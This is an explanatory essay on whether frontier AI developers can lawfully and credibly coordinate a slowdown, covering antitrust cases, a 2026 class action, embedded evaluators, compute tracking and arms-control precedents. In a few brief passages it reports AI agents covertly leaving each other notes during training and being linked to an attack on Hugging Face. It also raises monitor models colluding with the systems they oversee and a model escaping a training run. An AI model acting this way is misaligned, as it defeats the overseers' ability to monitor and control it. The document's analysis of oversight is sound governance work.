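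Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. These cases are slow and expensive, and plaintiffs usually lose them.

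No court has decided how to treat a joint slowdown in AI. The answer probably depends on what the companies agree to do:

- **A bare limit on progress.** A promise not to improve models faster than a certain rate looks much like a limit on output or quality. This version is the most likely to be illegal in itself.
- **A shared safety standard.** A promise to run certain tests before release might delay products as a side effect. A court would more likely weigh its effects, particularly if every company could still choose its own prices, products and release dates.
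- **Obedience to a law.** If Congress or a regulator sets the limit, the companies don't need to agree on one. They can each comply separately.

Good intentions may not protect an agreement between developers from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that Congress had chosen competition, and that defendants can't justify restricting it by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Advocates of pacing AI make a similar argument when they say that competition makes developers careless.

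Developers would have a better chance if they could show that their agreement helps customers. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court called for a closer look at dentists' limits on advertising before condemning them, partly because patients find it hard to judge the quality of dental work. AI customers find it hard to judge safety, so a common testing standard might help them compare products. This argument is much weaker for an agreement to slow AI development, because courts mainly count benefits to competition, and most people who would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe may never be customers.

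### The class action of September 2026

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

The plaintiffs' theory of harm is unusual because nobody raised a price. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, explains that they claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Subscribers pay for the best models and steady improvements, so if the companies agree to improve more slowly, subscribers get less for the same money. For example, someone who pays $20 a month for a service worth only $18 because of the agreement loses $2 a month. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover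 three times their losses, so the companies would owe that subscriber $6 for each month. The plaintiffs also want a court order to end the alleged agreement.

They rely mostly on executives' public statements as evidence of an agreement. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis as acceptance. They also cite the July letter in which AI employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and allege that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since that month. By their account, Altman said two days after the essay that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

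Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI then said that it wouldn't wait for one. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs also present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. The plaintiffs offer no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings.

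An agreement can be illegal even if it is public and no one signed a contract. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked for the same restrictions. The Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy from the way the distributors went along with it. The plaintiffs in *Buist* can argue that Amodei's essay worked like that letter.

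But those distributors changed their terms. Musk's "Dario is right" doesn't commit SpaceXAI to anything, and none of the September statements set a speed, a date or a penalty. Altman's promise to let in outside evaluators doesn't limit progress either. The July letter asked the government to act, and companies and their employees have a right to make such requests. If the case reaches the stage where the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, records of the working group would probably matter more than any of the posts.

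Harm is also hard to show. Levine notes that the plaintiffs concede the agreement hasn't yet affected products, because companies take months to develop them. But the plaintiffs say it has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release. Since then, Anthropic has released a model that set a record above the previous trend. A court can order companies to stop an agreement that only threatens harm, but plaintiffs must show a loss to get damages.

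The plaintiffs don't deny that AI is dangerous, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to the companies replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their argument leaves out the difficulty in the race models, where each company would prefer to slow down only if the others did too.

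When Levine updated his account on October 3, the court had not certified a class, and none of the four companies had answered the complaint. OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the others' on October 15. The first case conference, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, is set for December 23, 2026.

Even a weak lawsuit can change what companies are willing to do. A cautious lawyer could now advise executives not to praise a rival's safety proposal or publicly ask whether a plan is legal. That would discourage some collusion but also make honest cooperation harder for outsiders to see.

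### The argument over a waiver

Amodei wrote that the US government should mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could begin its safety work without a waiver.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Companies can already let in evaluators, publish safety research and report incidents without agreeing to restrict anything. But the second step of Amodei's plan includes limits on the rate of progress, which developers would have to agree on. Altman's reply therefore doesn't show that they could lawfully carry out that step.

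Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let "the most powerful companies in the history of the world" collaborate free of antitrust law, because they could collude and stifle competition. But *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill. The plaintiffs in *Buist* say Congress had enacted no exemption by the time they sued.

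The size of the companies' request is disputed. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration calls the request "moat-digging", meaning building barriers against competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a "ruse" but accepts that safety talks could go ahead within a suitable structure.

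Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects mainly to who would write the rules. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he agrees that AI needs guardrails but calls the leading companies' plan a cartel. He gives two precedents. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three credit-rating agencies a special status without publishing criteria for others to earn it. The agencies were paid by the companies whose debt they rated, and they later gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities that contributed to the financial crisis. In 1985, European carmakers won an exemption from competition rules after arguing that cars were too complex and safety-critical for just anyone to sell and service.

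The comparison with rating agencies is a good warning about auditors, because the companies that signed the White House accord can apparently choose their own evaluators, which invites the same conflict of interest. It works less well against a waiver that covers only conversations, since permission to discuss safety doesn't by itself let anyone certify competitors. Gomez also has a commercial interest, as Cohere competes with the companies he criticises and could have to follow rules it didn't help write. That doesn't make his objection wrong, and smaller firms are often the first to notice when a safety rule favours larger ones.

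The effect of an antitrust waiver would depend on what it covers. A waiver for test results, incidents and security threats would protect fairly harmless discussions that companies might otherwise avoid for fear of lawsuits. But if a waiver covered release dates, spending plans or the pace of improvement, companies could share the information that a cartel needs.

### What companies can do without a waiver

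US law already offers several routes, each with its own gaps.

| Route | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department tells companies whether it currently plans to challenge a proposed arrangement | Doesn't stop private lawsuits, and the department can change its mind |
| Advisory opinion | The Federal Trade Commission or its staff give similar guidance | Doesn't stop private lawsuits either |
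| Petitioning government | Companies can lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt competitors | Protects the request, but not a private agreement to act before the law passes |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts judge joint research by its effects, and companies that notify the government owe only single damages | Covers research and production ventures, and wouldn't obviously cover a slowdown |
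| Defense Production Act | Companies get a legal defence if they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises | Needs a willing administration and a link to national defence |

A review letter would suit a specific plan, such as a shared database of incidents, better than an arrangement that companies expect to change every few months as models improve. It also wouldn't have prevented *Buist*, a private lawsuit, although a favourable letter might have helped the defendants' case.

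The right to petition doesn't always protect companies that try to influence private standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel producers packed the annual meeting of a private fire-safety association with about 230 new members to vote to keep a competitor's plastic product out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court held that the vote wasn't protected lobbying, even though many local governments routinely turned the code into law. AI companies that write a private safety standard and expect governments to adopt it could also lack this protection.

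*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines proposals for cooperation between AI developers one by one, mainly under European law. The proposals that raise the most serious legal problems affect whether companies compete at all, or give them commercially sensitive information about each other. For example, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with another careful project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building human-level AI first. Mutual monitoring is also legally sensitive, because a company that checks its rival's training runs may learn what the rival plans to sell. Audits by outsiders and open technical standards are easier to design lawfully.

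Careful design can reduce these problems. If each developer reports its computing use to an independent evaluator, and the evaluator tells the others only whether everyone kept to the agreement, no developer needs to see a competitor's plans.

### European law

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty is similar to section 1. It distinguishes agreements whose purpose is to restrict competition from those that restrict it through their effects, and it mentions agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A joint cap on AI progress would limit technical development almost by definition.

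Unlike US law, the EU's Article 101 contains a general exception. Companies can defend a restrictive agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, and if its restrictions are indispensable and don't eliminate competition. This makes it easier to defend an agreement on safety grounds than under US law. But developers would have to prove all four conditions, and "indispensable" is hard to satisfy if a law could achieve the same result. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a violation.

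Europe also has less need for a private agreement, because much of what Amodei asked for became EU law in August 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). A company isn't colluding when it assesses its model because the AI Act requires it to. The Act doesn't limit how fast AI is developed, though, so developers who wanted a limit would still need an agreement or a new law.

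### Telling protective cooperation from collusion

The carmakers' emissions case shows that the same set of meetings can include both harmful and acceptable cooperation. The European Commission objected to the companies' agreement not to clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum, but it did not object to their agreement on a standard opening for the tank that holds the cleaning fluid. In 2023, the Commission published guidelines on environmental and social standards that competitors set together. Several of the conditions in those guidelines would apply well to AI safety, though they weren't written for it.

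| Question | Points to protection | Points to collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Can a member do more? | Each can adopt stricter safeguards | Members may not exceed the standard |
| What do members give up? | A specific dangerous activity | Competition on price, quality or customers |
| What do they tell each other? | Threats, incidents and test results | Prices, customers and release plans |
| Who can take part? | Any developer, on equal terms | Only the founding companies |
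| Who checks? | A regulator or evaluator that members don't control | The members themselves |
| When does it end? | At a set date, or when safeguards meet a published test | When the members choose |

Secrecy isn't on the list because it is an unreliable sign of harmful cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to hide the details of the cryptographic weaknesses they found, while the plaintiffs in *Buist* allege a conspiracy that took place largely on social media. Sincerity isn't on the list either, because executives who honestly fear a catastrophe can still write rules that protect their own market share, perhaps without noticing.

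A joint limit on pace can't pass every test, because it restricts how quickly products improve. That makes the other tests more important, especially who sets the limit and who decides when it ends. A limit set by a legislature is safer on both points than one negotiated by four companies, though companies can influence legislatures too.

Regulators could also test why developers want a slowdown by allowing a joint pause only if the companies freeze their subscription prices and use most of the computing power they save for safety research. These conditions would remove the profit from pausing, so a company that hoped for weaker competition would have much less reason to sign, while one that mainly wants time to make its models safer would lose little by accepting.

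## What would make an agreement between developers hold?

Even a lawful slowdown fails if a developer cheats on it. Developers would be tempted to cheat because one that carries on while the others pause "could inherit the lead", according to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. Each developer will keep its word only if it expects to lose more than it gains by cheating, and that depends heavily on how soon the others would find out.

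### How quickly would the others have to notice?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, slow detection made cooperation harder to sustain. If the others take $k$ rounds to notice, a developer has no reason to cheat as long as

$$\delta^k \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With the earlier payoffs, the right-hand side is 0.5. Suppose each round lasts a month and the developers are perfectly patient, so $\delta$ is below 1 only because somebody might gain an unbeatable lead and end the game. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented unless they have a source.)

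| Months before the others notice | Lowest $\delta$ that works | Highest monthly chance of the game ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 12 | 0.94 | 6% |

For patient developers, $\delta^k$ is the chance that the game is still going when the others notice cheating, where $k$ is how long they take to notice. For the agreement to hold, a developer that cheats must expect at least a 50% chance of facing retaliation. Verification raises that chance by shortening $k$.

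It doesn't have to be perfect. If the others have a chance $d$ of noticing in each round, the condition becomes

$$d \ge \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\cdot\frac{T-R}{R-P}.$$

With the same payoffs and a $\delta$ of 0.9, an 11% chance of noticing a violation each month is enough for the agreement to hold. Three independent detection methods with a 5% chance each would together reach 14%.

Both formulas assume that the game continues after a developer cheats. Suppose four months of secret work would give a developer an unbeatable lead. If its rivals notice after two months, they can start again and catch up, but after five months they have already lost. Recursive self-improvement could leave rivals very little time to notice cheating before the lead becomes unbeatable.

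If one undetected breach is enough to win, the threat of retaliation doesn't deter it, because there is no next round. The agreement then holds only if something stops the breach beforehand, such as an inspector with the power to halt a training run, or if developers don't want to win that way. If a company expects that secretly racing ahead would end in a catastrophe that harms it too, its payoff from cheating ($T$) is lower than its payoff from mutual cooperation ($R$), and it has little reason to cheat.

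### Embedded evaluators

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk directly to employees.

Outside testers have often seen only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells this kind of work, but the dates support its argument, because the agents had been leaving each other notes since May, during training.

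Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment, a workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR will publish its assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio are also evaluating the company.

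OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge because each assessor gets only the access its assessment needs. METR's first alignment assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. If OpenAI broke a promise about pace in another run, METR might never see it.

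An evaluator with full access could reveal most breaches of a pacing agreement, such as a training run that started early, a test that managers skipped, or a new model doing research it was supposed to stay out of. It could also notice a faster training algorithm, which is almost invisible from outside. AI-run research is harder to follow because there is so much of it. Greenblatt and the METR staff had to use an AI model for most of the reading when they reviewed 1,300 transcripts, and six people watching a whole company will need even more help from AI. These models could share the blind spots of the systems they monitor, or collude with them.

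Rivals also have to hear about the breach. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them. It cites information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and those facts would show whether it had kept to an agreed pace. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. An agreement could avoid part of this problem by having evaluators tell rivals only whether a company had complied.

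How soon evaluators report also matters. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. In the example, a three-month delay like this one would require a $\delta$ of at least 0.79. Evaluators who work on site at the developer should be faster, but only if they can raise an alarm before writing a full report.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that also hosts some of them. Gyges says that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it were held to the independence rules for accountants.

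How evaluators are funded is another concern. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, but Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic has promised to propose by December 15 how governments could support evaluators.

These objections are strong against relying on METR as a regulator but weaker against using it to verify an agreement, because rivals could treat a company's removal of METR as a breach.

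### Tracking computing power

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so a very large run is hard to hide completely. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips could occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, which inspectors would compare with the developer's account of the run. This could expose a run that a developer had hidden or described as smaller than it was.

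Counting a developer's chips is easier than finding out how it uses them, since the same chips can serve customers, test safeguards or train the next model. Anthropic concedes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

Better algorithms also weaken any limit on computing power. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a developer held to a fixed amount of computing could, after two years, do what once took

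$$2^{24/8} = 8$$

times as much. If AI systems speed up the search for better algorithms, the limit will weaken faster. The experiments behind those algorithms can be much smaller than a final training run, so inspectors who watch only the largest runs would miss them.

A limit on all the computing power a company uses for research would cover more, since AI systems doing research need chips both to run and to carry out experiments. But somebody would have to check how every large group of chips was being used. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) warns that an effective pause would mean systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. That seems overstated while frontier training needs enormous data centres, but it will become more accurate as the same results take fewer chips.

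### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reports can reveal a breach that leads to an accident, such as a model escaping from a training run that its developer had promised not to start. But they would miss a company that secretly finds a better algorithm, or lets its AI systems run research around the clock, if nothing goes wrong.

Reporting rules also depend on the developer noticing the incident. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI took more than a week to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

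Whistleblowers can reveal what a company is deliberately hiding. After the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, it built up a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Whistleblowing can therefore work when everything else has failed, but in this case it took 17 years, which is a very large $k$.

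Whistleblowing also works less well when few people know the secret. If 50 employees know about a breach and each has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. If only five know, the chance falls to 10%. As AI systems take over research, fewer people will see what a project does, so whistleblowers will be least useful against the breach that worries Amodei most.

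Legal protection for whistleblowers also has gaps. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, but a company that breaks a private promise about its pace of development isn't necessarily creating such a danger. An agreement could close this gap by requiring each company to let its staff report breaches to the evaluators.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

On November 30, Amodei proposed a legal limit on how soon a new model may help to build better ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the main passages. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end, companies already use AI for mundane jobs such as writing code that filters training data. At the other, each model would build its successor without any human intervention or understanding. He calls this "full RSI" and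 thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt.

He would separate the two with a waiting period. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic is starting with 14 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that safety and security work is exempt and that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

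Häggström finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He calculates that if we are six model generations away from losing control, the waits would add up to 84 days. Even that delay assumes no progress happens during the waits, which he admits is optimistic.

The older model can go on doing research while the new one waits. If the new model would make research $s$ times as fast, a wait of $w$ days delays progress by only

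$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right).$$

With $s=1.5$, a 14-day wait delays research by less than 5 days and a 90-day wait delays it by 30. With $s=3$, the same waits delay it by about 9 and 60 days. The limit therefore delays research most when a new model speeds it up most, which is also when full self-improvement is closest. But a 14-day wait serves more as practice than as a way to slow research, and the six-week delay in training probably slows Anthropic more.

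The wait also gives evaluators something specific to check, since a company's logs should show which model worked on which project. But it leaves several terms for somebody to define:

- **"Significantly greater capabilities."** A developer could train a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, so that none of them ever triggers the wait.
- **The end of training.** Developers often go on training a model in stages. The clock could start before the model is finished, or never.
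- **Research on capabilities.** A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also more useful. A company could honestly count the same project as either kind of research.
- **Using the model.** Even if the new model stays away from research, it might write training data for an older model that isn't subject to the wait.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as a government regulating how soon developers in its territory reach a specified level of capability, however they get there. This definition covers gains from both faster algorithms and AI-run research. But someone would have to measure the capabilities of models that the public never sees, and a developer would gain from making those models look weaker than they are.

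Similarly, Amodei's fifth principle would block the training or release of models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities. He also credits OpenAI with a new metric based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The metric takes little compute and works on unreleased models, but it can miss improvements from later training or better tools.

### Promises that depend on rivals

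In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This condition suits a stag hunt, in which each player does best to cooperate if the others do. But nobody could verify a slowdown at the time, so Anthropic gave up nothing by saying so. If every developer takes the same position and waits for proof that the others have slowed down, none of them will slow down.

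*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, ties the pause to a test so that no developer has to go first out of goodwill. Developers check their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, which also pause related work. They resume once they have analysed the danger and taken adequate precautions.

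The weak point is relying on developers to test their own models, because a failed test stops their work. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme, from voluntary pausing to a legal duty to pause. In one, a single auditor tests several developers' models. METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI is a small step in that direction, although neither company has agreed to pause if the other's model fails.

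Companies have also made their own safety policies depend on what rivals do, mostly to allow themselves more freedom. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced an earlier, stricter promise to hold back with a promise to delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If the race is close and no company is sure that it leads, a condition like this might never apply to any of them.

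Häggström rejects any conditions on pausing, because he thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic had already argued that a pause by one company would change who is in the lead and accomplish much less than a joint pause. Both could be right, since stopping alone may be the decent thing to do and still achieve little unless others follow.

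Another problem with conditional promises is that the punishment for cheating is to start racing again, which hurts the public as well as the cheat. A false accusation can also restart the race. If evaluators have a 2% chance each month of wrongly reporting a breach, a "grim trigger" rule, which permanently ends the agreement at the first reported breach, would have a 22% chance of ending an agreement that everyone is keeping within a year. A fine, or a temporary loss of access to new chips, would punish a cheat without restarting the race, but private companies can't easily impose either on each other. Felstead warned in June 2026, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law could stop them from even agreeing to pause.

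Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that each company could put a development speed limit in its own safety policy. A responsible third party would have to sign off on any decision to improve capabilities rapidly, which would assure rivals that the company was behaving responsibly. Since each company would adopt its limit independently, these limits should be easier to defend in court than a contract between competitors.

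### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement can fail even if all its members keep to it, because an outsider can catch up. In December 2026, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, a Chinese one, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Parekh reports Amodei's view that the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months.

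Open-weight developers would catch up if they kept their pace while the others paused for three months. Anthropic's six-week delay alone is half that time. But Raschka's estimate is based on benchmark scores of public models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead may be longer.

Open-weight models are a particular problem for a speed limit. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with enough chips can use it for AI research, with no waiting period and no evaluator present. Nobody can recall the copies. Open-weight developers therefore have to join an agreement before they release a model, while there are still only a few companies to check.

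Amodei's answer to China is partly to slow it down. Mowshowitz lists three bills that he supports, including the Chip Security Act, which would help the United States track where exported chips end up. Tighter controls could lengthen the American lead and so allow a longer slowdown, but they could also convince China that a pacing agreement is meant to keep it in second place.

### China and the experience of arms control

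The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to slow its development. According to a White House summary quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two governments used a summit in September to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both measures, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

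On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the US-China AI incident channel as a plan. He said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep humans in control of them, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

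The Cold War offers an encouraging but modest precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and promised in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents. Neither step limited weapons, and the two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972.

The 1972 SALT I agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads. Both countries then fitted more warheads to each missile. A limit on computing power could fail in the same way, because developers could shift their effort to improving algorithms, which the limit would not cover.

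Anthropic's example is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. For 13 years, each side kept inspectors permanently stationed at a missile plant in the other's territory, an arrangement much like embedded evaluation. The treaty also shows how slow detection can be. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, but US officials believed the tests had begun as early as 2008. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

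In a repeated game, an agreement needs the threat of retaliation to hold, but it doesn't need a world government to enforce it. Nobody could force the United States or the Soviet Union to comply with the missile treaty, yet it worked for years because each side knew that the other could rearm. The Internet Governance Project objects that even if governments could reliably detect cheating, they couldn't force a powerful country to comply. That objection becomes serious if a cheater could win before anybody retaliates.

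The bigger difference between AI and earlier arms control is how much time is available. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a verified pause as an extremely complex form of arms control, attempted under time pressure. Anthropic says that earlier inspection systems and the trust behind them took decades to build, and that there won't be that much time with AI. The history of arms control is therefore a better reason to start inspections early than to expect a treaty soon.

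### How well are the conditions met today?

In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* named three things a pause would need: a way to confirm that rivals had stopped, agreed thresholds for what counts as too fast, and a body with the standing to call a pause. None existed at the time, and by December companies had begun work only on the first. The table ranks the conditions from most to least fully met.

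| Condition | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Few members that deal with each other repeatedly | Largely met among the leading US companies |
| Members that prefer joint restraint to a race | Plausible: their leaders say so, and Anthropic has accepted some delay |
| Fast detection | Begun at Anthropic and OpenAI, with limits on what evaluators see or publish |
| A clear rule and somebody to apply it | Proposals only, apart from Anthropic's 14-day experiment |
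| A penalty for breaking a promise about pace | None, apart from a return to racing |
| Outsiders that join or stay behind | Hardly met: a short lead, and no talks with China on a common limit |

The order of the last two is debatable, because a law could impose penalties and cover American developers outside the agreement at the same time, though it would not cover developers in China.

The table leaves out whether there will be a next round, because nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive. If a developer could turn a secret head start into an unbeatable lead within weeks, evaluators who publish every few months would be too slow, however independent they were. They would need to monitor training as it happens and be able to contact someone who can stop it.
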